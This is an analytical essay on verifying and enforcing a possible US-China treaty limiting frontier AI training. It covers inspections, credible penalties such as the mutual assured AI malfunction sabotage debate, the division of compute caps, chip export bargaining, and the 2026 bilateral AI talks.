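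Faster chips let a violator fit the same training run into a smaller building, and methods of training over slow connections let the violator spread it over several buildings. Both make it possible to carry out larger runs at sites too small for satellites to find.

The parties could respond by restricting research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions, and acknowledges that this kind of work could also help people evade them. The parties could also start tracking chips early. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to search for chips that owners hid before the agreement began. Those hidden chips would still become more dangerous as algorithms improved, but their number would not grow.

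### What inspections expose

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between deterring cheating and exposing secrets applies to most of these methods. Deterring a breach requires closer monitoring when the breach could succeed quickly, would bring a large advantage or looks like permitted work. A secret training run would likely meet all three conditions. The risk of exposing other secrets is greatest when they are close to what inspectors need to see.

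Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. To be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors had to visit the palaces where Saddam lived and question the office that had hidden the weapons programs and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and many American officials took this as a sign that it still had weapons, although it had suspended its programs by 1996. If a government refused to open a data centre, its rival would similarly not know whether it was hiding a breach or protecting its security.

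Coe and Vaynman also explain why a country may accept one kind of limit but reject another. They compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while turning the material into weapons is quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, perhaps at any of several military bases. By this reasoning, countries should accept inspectors more readily in chip factories than in data centres.

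The most valuable secret in a data centre is the model's weights, the parameters that training produces. A rival that copied them would have the model without paying for the training run. Inspectors who repeat parts of a run would also see its data and code, and learn how the developer trains its models. Passing this on would help the follower catch up faster, which by Gan's formula would shrink the response window and could undermine the agreement.

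Military data centres are even harder to inspect, because inspectors might learn what intelligence or targeting work a site does and how to attack it. But exempting military sites would leave an obvious gap, since a base could easily supply the 1.6 MW needed for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Ways to reveal less

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the 1980s while negotiating the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final design gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor showed whether each missile that left was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Both governments knew this would miss some violations but decided it was good enough.

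A power meter on a data centre's supply cable can also reveal training without showing the model. It might therefore suit a military site, although its readings would still show when the site was busy.

Cryptography could allow checks that reveal even less. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine. A developer could, for example, prove without handing over its records that a declared run stayed below the limit. The idea has support in China too. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

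Such a proof covers only the data that goes into it, so it cannot show that the developer has no other cluster. Inspectors would still need to count chips and search for hidden sites. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether each side had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and that trust might be harder to arrange than the technology.

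### What the two countries could use now

Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and American researchers, divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and treat them as complementary. They want governments to begin by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, a government could replace a promise to develop AI responsibly with the claim that no training run at a particular site exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP that year. They find that arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry, and they want both countries to be able to trust that research.

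On the evidence above, the United States and China could already use satellites, document checks and on-site inspectors. They could probably add location checks and chip recalls within about a year, if both agreed to them. Power meters still need tests at real data centres, and trusted records of a cluster's work are further off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

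A treaty signed before better verification tools exist would have to be cruder. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Until those tools exist, the country with more chips in use would lose more by signing.

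## Which penalties for a breach are credible

Catching violators deters breaches only if a penalty is likely to follow. A penalty is credible if the injured country would still choose to carry it out after a breach. By then the threat has failed to deter, so the country weighs only what it would gain and lose by acting now. Gan applied this test to restarting development, but it applies to every other penalty too.

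The RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would also hurt the country that made them. This is less of a problem for nuclear threats, because even a small chance of a nuclear attack worries the other side. A government can make a smaller threat more believable by announcing exactly what it will punish and how. But this also tells a rival what it can do without being punished, and leaders dislike limiting their options. Mueller points to many cases in the past decade in which American and Russian leaders failed to carry out threats they had announced this way. Some retaliation is credible without any announcement, because it serves the injured country's own interests.

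### What each penalty could do

The table gives rough estimates for a case in which the United States or China punishes the other.

| Penalty | Time to take effect | Cost to the punisher | Risk of escalation | Effect on the violator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Weeks to months | Money and a more dangerous race | An unrestricted race | Offsets it but does not remove it |
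| Cutting off chips | Months to years | Lost sales | Moderate | Slows further progress |
| Trade or financial sanctions | Months to years | Losses for its own businesses | Moderate | None directly |
| Cutting power at declared sites | Minutes | Low | Low if the host government agrees | Stops declared chips but not hidden ones |
| Cyberattack or covert sabotage | Days, if prepared in advance | Low at first | High and hard to predict | Delays it |
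| Military strikes | Hours to days | Possibly a war | Very high | Destroys known sites but not copies of a model |

No penalty reliably takes away a finished model. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about one terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so a violator could keep a copy on a portable drive. Resuming development is the most credible response because it benefits the injured country by giving it a chance to catch up. But it also ends the restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

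A violator cut off from new chips keeps those it already has. Suppose imports would have doubled its compute every six months. Without them, it would have half the compute it otherwise would after six months, and a quarter after a year. If research runs twice as fast with four times the compute, as Gan assumes, the violator's research would run at 71% of the speed it would otherwise have reached after six months, and 50% after a year. That would slow a long project but would probably come too late to stop a breakout that needed only a few more months.

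The target can also partly evade a cutoff of chips. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. It also cites estimates that the West's control over key parts of the chip supply chain will last five to ten years. China has no similar control over American chip supplies, so this penalty works mainly against China, the follower.

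Financial sanctions are slower still and do not affect the chips or the model. Governments could make them more credible by committing to them in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of such commitments a significant gap in American strategy. It proposes sanctions and diplomatic consequences for countries that steal model weights or attack AI infrastructure, set out in a detailed, largely classified plan and a vaguer public statement. A government could prepare for treaty breaches in the same way, although companies that lost business would still press it to back down.

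An agreement that gathered all chips into monitored sites would allow a much faster response. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator could cut the power to a whole site from a single point, and inspectors could then check that the chips stayed off. This would work well against a company that defied its own government, but a government that had ordered the breach could expel the inspectors and switch the power back on.

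*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes furthest and would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Many treaties leave such threats implicit, but the notes to this one argue that stating the threat openly deters better because the incentives are clear, and that written conditions make misuse less likely. The threat is meant to deter even a government that believes superintelligence would benefit it.

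Such a government might not believe the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that either country might take that risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A threat of force is therefore least credible early in a breach, when force would be most likely to succeed.

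### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on sabotage, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argued that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, that country could dominate all the others, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either risk would give its rivals reason to stop the project.

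Rivals could respond to a country's bid for dominance by covertly interfering with its training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A country that expected this response would have little to gain from such a bid. If both sides reasoned this way, both would hold back.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These precedents are imperfect models for the United States and China, because neither Germany nor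 Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them despite the cyberattacks.

#### Where the red line would be

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing a red line. The other side must be able to monitor and explain that line, and must have the means and the will to act. The harm it threatens must exceed the rival's gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

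Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line for sabotage. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to respond if the research speeds up sharply. Developers also automate their work gradually, so a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The proposal expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a country can't credibly threaten a project it can't see without those inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

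Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive the attack must be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Talks could make the lines clearer over time, and inspections could support earlier lines. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

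This objection is weaker when sabotage is a penalty for breaking a treaty, because both sides have accepted the training threshold in advance and inspectors would already be watching the declared sites. Hidden sites would remain a problem, since a country can't sabotage a site it hasn't found.

#### Whether sabotage would work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined country to rebuild damaged data centres, spread its training over several sites or move underground. MIRI doubts that cyberattacks would do lasting damage, because developers watch training runs closely and can restore a copy saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could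 hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, today's frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. Protecting them would take time and money away from research. They also say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because it could push a rival towards less dangerous methods and slow it down while governments negotiate. This more modest goal is easier to defend than the claim that no country would dare to try building superintelligence, but it makes MAIM a much weaker guarantee.

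Delaying the violator could still help to enforce an agreement. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting development makes cooperation fail eight months sooner. Sabotage that immediately set the violator back by two months would offset the delay in restarting.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a different problem, which is that a country that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that continued defiance would justify harsher measures. An agreement addresses the problem better, because a country that complies also gets its rival's restraint, which it would lose by cheating.

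#### Whether sabotage would start a war

The threat of escalation could deter a state from sabotaging a rival's data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague red lines work. If that threat protects the American power grid, it could also protect American data centres from Chinese sabotage.

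A covert attack might avoid retaliation because the victim could not prove who was responsible. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works even if no one knows who carried out the sabotage, because a developer fears losing the project whoever attacks it. But if an accident ruined a training run, the developer might blame an innocent rival.

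Mazarr and the other RAND critics warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so intensely that it is likely to misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it by adding agreed escalation steps, regular talks and inspections. They have a point about the race, but those measures would make the race safer even without the threat of sabotage.

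*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Replies defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article go further, suggesting that countries might agree to keep their chips in a few large, vulnerable places.

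Mazarr recommends almost the opposite. The United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI programs, and would disperse and protect its own in case the other broke its promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. Resilience would make a first strike less tempting, but it would weaken sabotage as a penalty for cheating and could make secret training harder to find.

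The choice depends partly on how decisive a lead in AI would be. Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, argues that even highly advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm or conquer a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, the injured country would have time to use slower penalties and little reason to risk a war. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so an exaggerated fear of a rival's lead could still provoke an attack.

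### The temptation to make a new deal

Most of these penalties hurt both sides, so after a breach both would gain by agreeing to drop them. A party that expects this is less deterred from violating the agreement.

In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. Suppose that inspectors catch a breakout in time. The victim has threatened to race, but the two countries would together gain 3.0 by renewing the pause instead. If they split that gain equally, the violator ends up with 2.5, the same as if it had complied. Since it would get 3.2 if it succeeded, only certain detection would deter it.

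A tougher victim of a breach might demand compensation for renewing the pause. The table shows how much monitoring would then be needed to deter a breakout with a 12-month response window.

| Violator's payoff if caught | Chance of detection needed | Findings a month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (open race) | 32% | 0.032 |
| 1.5 | 41% | 0.044 |
| 2.0 | 58% | 0.073 |
| 2.5 (full forgiveness) | 100% | No finite number |

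The countries in the example will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. The agreement is therefore impossible if both countries expect a new bargain to leave the violator with more than about 1.76. The victim's threat to restart would pass Gan's test because restarting is better for the victim than doing nothing, but negotiating would be better than either.

Negotiators could avoid this with a penalty that benefits the injured country. In a simple prisoners' dilemma, each country gets 2 a round if both comply, and a lone violator gets 3 while the other gets −1. If the violator must then comply for one round while the injured country trains above the cap, the injured country gets 3 in that round. It would get only 2 by forgiving the breach, so it has no reason to let the violator off. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would still carry out its penalties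 when given the chance to bargain again. The violator gains 1 by cheating and loses 3 in the next round, so the penalty deters a country that values a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as one today. Such a country would also rather serve the penalty than leave the agreement. If the penalty were instead for both countries to suspend the deal for one round, they would have to value the next round at least half as much as the present one for it to deter cheating.

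Temporarily letting the injured country train larger models could be dangerous, because it might give that country a decisive lead. A violator that feared such a lead would refuse to accept the penalty. The violator could instead hand over some of its chips, which would compensate the injured country without necessarily raising the training cap, but this would still require the violator's cooperation.

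A treaty could also make leniency harder to arrange by adapting the World Trade Organization's rule on retaliation. After a finding of breach, chip suppliers would have to stop deliveries unless every party, including the injured one, voted to continue them. The injured country could still sell its vote, but the others could not waive the penalty without its consent.

### Would a treaty bind only the United States?

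Dodge and Hochberg argue that an AI treaty would restrain the United States and leave China free to cheat. American companies would mostly comply, because American law generally supports enforcing treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not comply. They believe China favours AI arms control for this reason, and because slowing everyone else helps a country that is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

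The difference between the two legal systems matters less than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. American law did not prevent the steel tariffs of 2002, which ended only when European retaliation was close. It also would not prevent the United States from responding openly to Chinese cheating if the treaty allowed a party to suspend its own limits after a breach. The example of Versailles points to a different problem. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to act, and courts in Berlin could hardly have made up for that.

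China has sometimes enforced rules effectively without independent courts. During its campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. In civilian nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts inspections alongside Chinese agencies in Party-led ministries. AI companies bring growth and prestige to their regions, so local officials might shield them too. An agreement would therefore probably need central inspectors in China as well as foreign ones.

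These cases suggest that Beijing could make companies and local officials comply if it wanted to. That power would not help if Beijing itself ordered a secret training run. Only penalties from outside China could deter that, and the main ones don't depend on Chinese courts. The United States could resume its own training and could press its allies to stop supplying China with chips and chipmaking equipment.

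Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China these technologies now, without a treaty. But if the United States and its allies already withheld everything they could, China would have no further supplies to lose by cheating on an agreement. The threat to cut off chips will also weaken as China learns to make advanced chips itself, so a long agreement would have to rely more on the threat to resume development.

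The two countries do differ in how easily outsiders could discover a breach. The press, lawsuits and employees of private companies would be more likely to expose a secret program in the United States than in China. Suppose that these sources supplied half of the 0.032 findings a month needed to deter a breakout in the United States, and none in China. Inspectors would then have to supply twice as many findings in China to deter a breach equally well. A treaty with identical inspection rules would therefore favour China, while one that corrected for the difference would require China to accept more intrusive inspections than the United States.

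## What the United States and China would each have to concede

The two governments would have to settle more than inspections. The table lists the main terms of a limit on frontier AI and what each country would probably have to concede on them.

| Term | American concession | Chinese concession |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the limit | Shutting down chips it already runs | Cancelling growth it has planned |
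| Present ranking | Letting China catch up | Staying behind |
| Shares of permitted compute | A smaller share than it has now | A smaller share than its size might justify |
| Chips and models | Lifting export controls | No more copying of American models, fewer open releases |
| Burden of inspection | More sites to open, because it has more chips | More intrusive visits, because fewer secrets leak |
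| Control of the inspecting body | A body that Washington can't direct | A body outside the United Nations |

Negotiators could hardly settle these terms one at a time, because a concession on one changes the value of the others. The level of the cap is the easiest term to quantify.

### Equal caps, proportional cuts and freezes

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute for frontier AI and China has 40 (both figures are invented). The last column of the table assumes each country eventually uses its whole allowance.

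| Rule | US allowance | Chinese allowance | US shuts down | China shuts down | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Equal cap of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal cap of 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal cap of 35 | 35 | 35 | 65 | 5 | 1 |

The freeze and the equal cap of 70 both allow 140 units in total, and the proportional cut and the equal cap of 35 both allow 70. The rules in each pair differ only in how they divide the units. The United States does better under the rule that keeps the ratio at 2.5, and China does better under the equal cap.

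In a proportional cut, the leader concedes nothing on ranking. American negotiators could still complain that they were shutting down 50 units against China's 20, and Chinese negotiators could answer that they were as far behind as before. On Gan's assumption that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, American research would be about 1.6 times as fast as Chinese research both before and after the cut, and both would slow by 29%.

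Other principles would give very different shares. Dividing the 140 units by population, for example, would give the United States about 27 and China 113. China could hardly expect to get that many, but asking for them might be a useful opening bid.

Which side a freeze favours also depends on what would happen without one. Suppose American officials expect their own stock to double every year while export controls hold China's growth to 50%. They foresee 400 units against 90 after two years, a ratio of 4.4, so they think a freeze at today's ratio of 2.5 favours China. If Chinese officials expect domestic factories to triple their stock every year, they foresee 400 against 360 and think the same freeze favours the United States. Both could still sign if they feared the race enough. But if each government is confident about its own chip supply, even a freeze that requires neither side to shut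 anything down could fail.

The choice of cap affects how good the inspections must be. If China hid 10 units under the freeze, it would still be well behind, with 50 units to America's 100. Under the equal cap of 35, the same 10 units would put it ahead by 45 to 35. If the United States accepted an equal cap, it would therefore need inspectors who could find much smaller hidden stocks, and China would need the same assurance about the United States. One natural exchange would be for the United States to accept a more equal cap and for China to accept stricter inspections.

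### Chips and models as part of the price

A right to 70 or 100 units would be worth little to China if it couldn't get the chips. If Chinese factories could add only 10 units a year, China would need three years to reach the cap of 70 and six to reach the cap of 100. The United States could agree to an equal cap and still keep its lead for years by refusing to sell chips, so Chinese negotiators would presumably want to settle the cap and the export controls together.

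American policy on chip exports has followed two approaches. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after the Trump administration decided in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, calls them "freeze-in-place" and "sliding scale". Under freeze-in-place, the Biden administration sought as wide a lead as possible and kept tightening the limits on what China could buy. Under a sliding scale, American companies may sell better chips as Chinese chips improve, which is meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Neither approach requires China to limit its training in return. To trade chips for a cap on training, Washington would have to make sales depend on inspections instead of on the progress of Huawei, China's main AI chip designer.

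Models are harder to trade, because a seller can't take them back. Washington accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their models, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls this a centrepiece of China's global AI strategy. A rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models would therefore be a bigger concession for China than for the United States, where the leading developers mostly keep their weights private. China might ask for supervised access to American models in exchange, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model compensates the laggard with older discoveries.

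### The threat of throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They wrote in October, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. The paper is about a pacing deal, which deliberately slows the improvement of frontier models without necessarily stopping it. They want Washington to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious targets are China's supplies of chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

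In Fearon's terms, throttling makes failing to reach a deal worse for China. If both stocks would otherwise double every year, China stays at 40% of the American level with or without a freeze. If throttling held China's growth to 50% a year while the American stock kept doubling, then without a freeze China would fall to less than a quarter of the American level within two years.

The word "permanently" leaves room for a timetable. The United States could stay at 100 units while China's cap started at 40 and rose by 10 a year. China's cap would reach 60 after two years and equal the American one after six, and the United States could stop the increases if inspectors found a breach. Beijing might find this acceptable, since the alternative is throttling. Washington would be harder to persuade, because officials there would have to explain why they were scheduling the end of the American lead.

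One anecdote offers some support for the claim about second place. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had spent more than a decade building towards nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". A single remark by an unnamed person is weak evidence, but it suggests why a country that is behind might distrust an invitation to coordinate.

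For a threat to work, China must also believe that the export restrictions will end if it signs. Rhodium Group distinguishes controls meant to contain Chinese chipmaking from those meant for bargaining, but the H20 chip shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Washington had allowed H20 sales in return for access to rare earth magnets. Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. If Chinese officials can't tell which controls are negotiable, they have little reason to make concessions to get them removed.

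#### China can throttle too

China dominates the supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. During the trade fight of 2025 it restricted export licences for them, which threatened production lines around the world. Rhodium Group reads the H20 decision partly as an admission that this pressure worked. The episode is a poor precedent for Goldstein and Salib's plan, because Washington tightened its controls, China retaliated, and Washington then loosened one of them without getting any limit on AI.

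China later suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The supply of rare earths was still in dispute when Trump and Xi met in Beijing, so China could easily respond to new US export restrictions with the same controls.

#### Self-reliance

Pressure may also lead China to do without American chips. Rhodium Group argues that the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Loosening them would not necessarily reverse this. Under a sliding scale, Washington must allow better American chips whenever Huawei's improve, which gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei.

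Washington can't get much by threatening to withhold Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, because China has chosen not to buy it. The United States lifted its ban on H200 sales to China in January 2026 and imposed a 25% charge on them, The Washington Times reported. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but according to Asia Times, Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing had urged companies to favour domestic chips. In November, Bessent still described "a paucity of orders".

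But China's drive for self-reliance has not yet brought parity in AI chips. In mid-2025, estimates of Huawei's output of AI chips for the year ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, while Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips. In November 2026, Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind". Chinese developers also rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict that as well. A threat to cut off rented computing power or chipmaking machines would therefore give the United States more leverage than a threat about the H200, at least until Chinese factories catch up.

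#### Concessions that can't be taken back

If the United States had 100 units of chips and China had 40, selling China 30 more as a reward for a deal would reduce the American stock from 2.5 times China's to about 1.4 times. If China then left the deal, no American penalty would recover the chips. The danger is greatest when the United States delivers the reward before China has to show restraint.

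If China closed factories or slowed its own chip industry in return for American supplies, it could later lose those supplies as well. Washington can reimpose export controls with a single new rule, and it tightened them in November after loosening them in January.

Selling chips in small instalments would reduce the American risk. If each delivery of five units followed a successful inspection and China then left the agreement, the United States would lose at most the chips already delivered. Renting would be safer still, because an owner can cut off a customer's access at once. But the November restrictions removed part of this option, and China would dislike depending on its rival for compute. Rhodium Group says Beijing's core security principle is not to leave the country at the mercy of its chief adversary.

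### Pausing before negotiating

The AI Futures Project would reverse the order of moves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The group thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States can't gain the necessary time alone.

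The group proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. If that failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

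A pause would be more convincing than a speech because it requires a sacrifice. It would also answer an argument that each side has used against the other. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Around the same time, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) said in a post that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies. One side has to move first, and the country in the lead is in a better position to do so.

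If the United States paused alone during the talks, its lead would shrink. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a follower that kept working during a one-sided pause would cut a six-month lead to about three and a half months after three months, and to less than two months after six. China would therefore gain by dragging out the talks and promising to sign soon. Announcing an end date for the pause would limit the loss but leave less time to negotiate.

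The fallback also requires Washington to distinguish deadlock, in which China is determined to race, from holding out, in which China wants an equal cap. If Washington mistook holding out for deadlock, it would restart a race that a better offer could have prevented. It could reduce this risk by offering several different deals during the pause, including one that ended in equality, and seeing whether China refused them all.

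Goldstein and Salib's approach protects the lead better but is more likely to look like an attempt to hold China back. The two approaches could be combined in a short pause, with an offer of gradual equality and a stated plan to resume and throttle if China refused. Whether Beijing saw this as an offer or an ultimatum would depend a lot on relations at the time.

### The talks of 2026

Neither government has publicly made any of these offers in the talks so far. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had made no similar statement.

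China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. Bessent wanted protocols for AI agents that escape control and for non-state actors, and expected officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

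Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and adding that China took the same position. In public, however, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Over the next two days, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Americans said the next exchange would happen "by" November and the Chinese said "in" November, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. In mid-November the channel still had no public rules about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are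 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The new chip restrictions followed on 16 November.

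Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for human control of AI but no military commitment. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

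It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent may have meant that discussion. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. No separate session had been publicly reported by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

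### Hard bargaining or no bargaining yet

Judging by the public record, talks have not reached the terms of a limit. Neither government has publicly proposed a number, a base year or a way of dividing compute. The military commitment is the most specific promise, and neither country appears to have given up anything to make it.

The United States and China have bargained hard over chips, tariffs and rare earths, but each was trying to get better trade terms. The November restrictions could have been the kind of threat that Goldstein and Salib recommend, but Bessent presented them simply as proper controls. An offer to relax them in exchange for a cap would be a clear sign that negotiations over terms had begun.

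The CCTV post comes closest to an opening position. Its first condition was that the two sides separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. Otherwise, Washington could present a freeze on its rival as a safety measure. The second condition was that American companies accept investigation and outside audits first. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets most of this condition, because the government restricts releases of some American models under an unpublished framework that exempts Chinese open-weight ones. The post also mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of seriously harmful capabilities, which the two sides could negotiate.

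Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes. The governments clearly delivered one, a channel for urgent warnings, and partly delivered another by setting a date for further talks. A third was a shared definition of a security threat that would justify pacing, but they published none. Without one, they can't say what a cap is supposed to prevent or how low it has to be.

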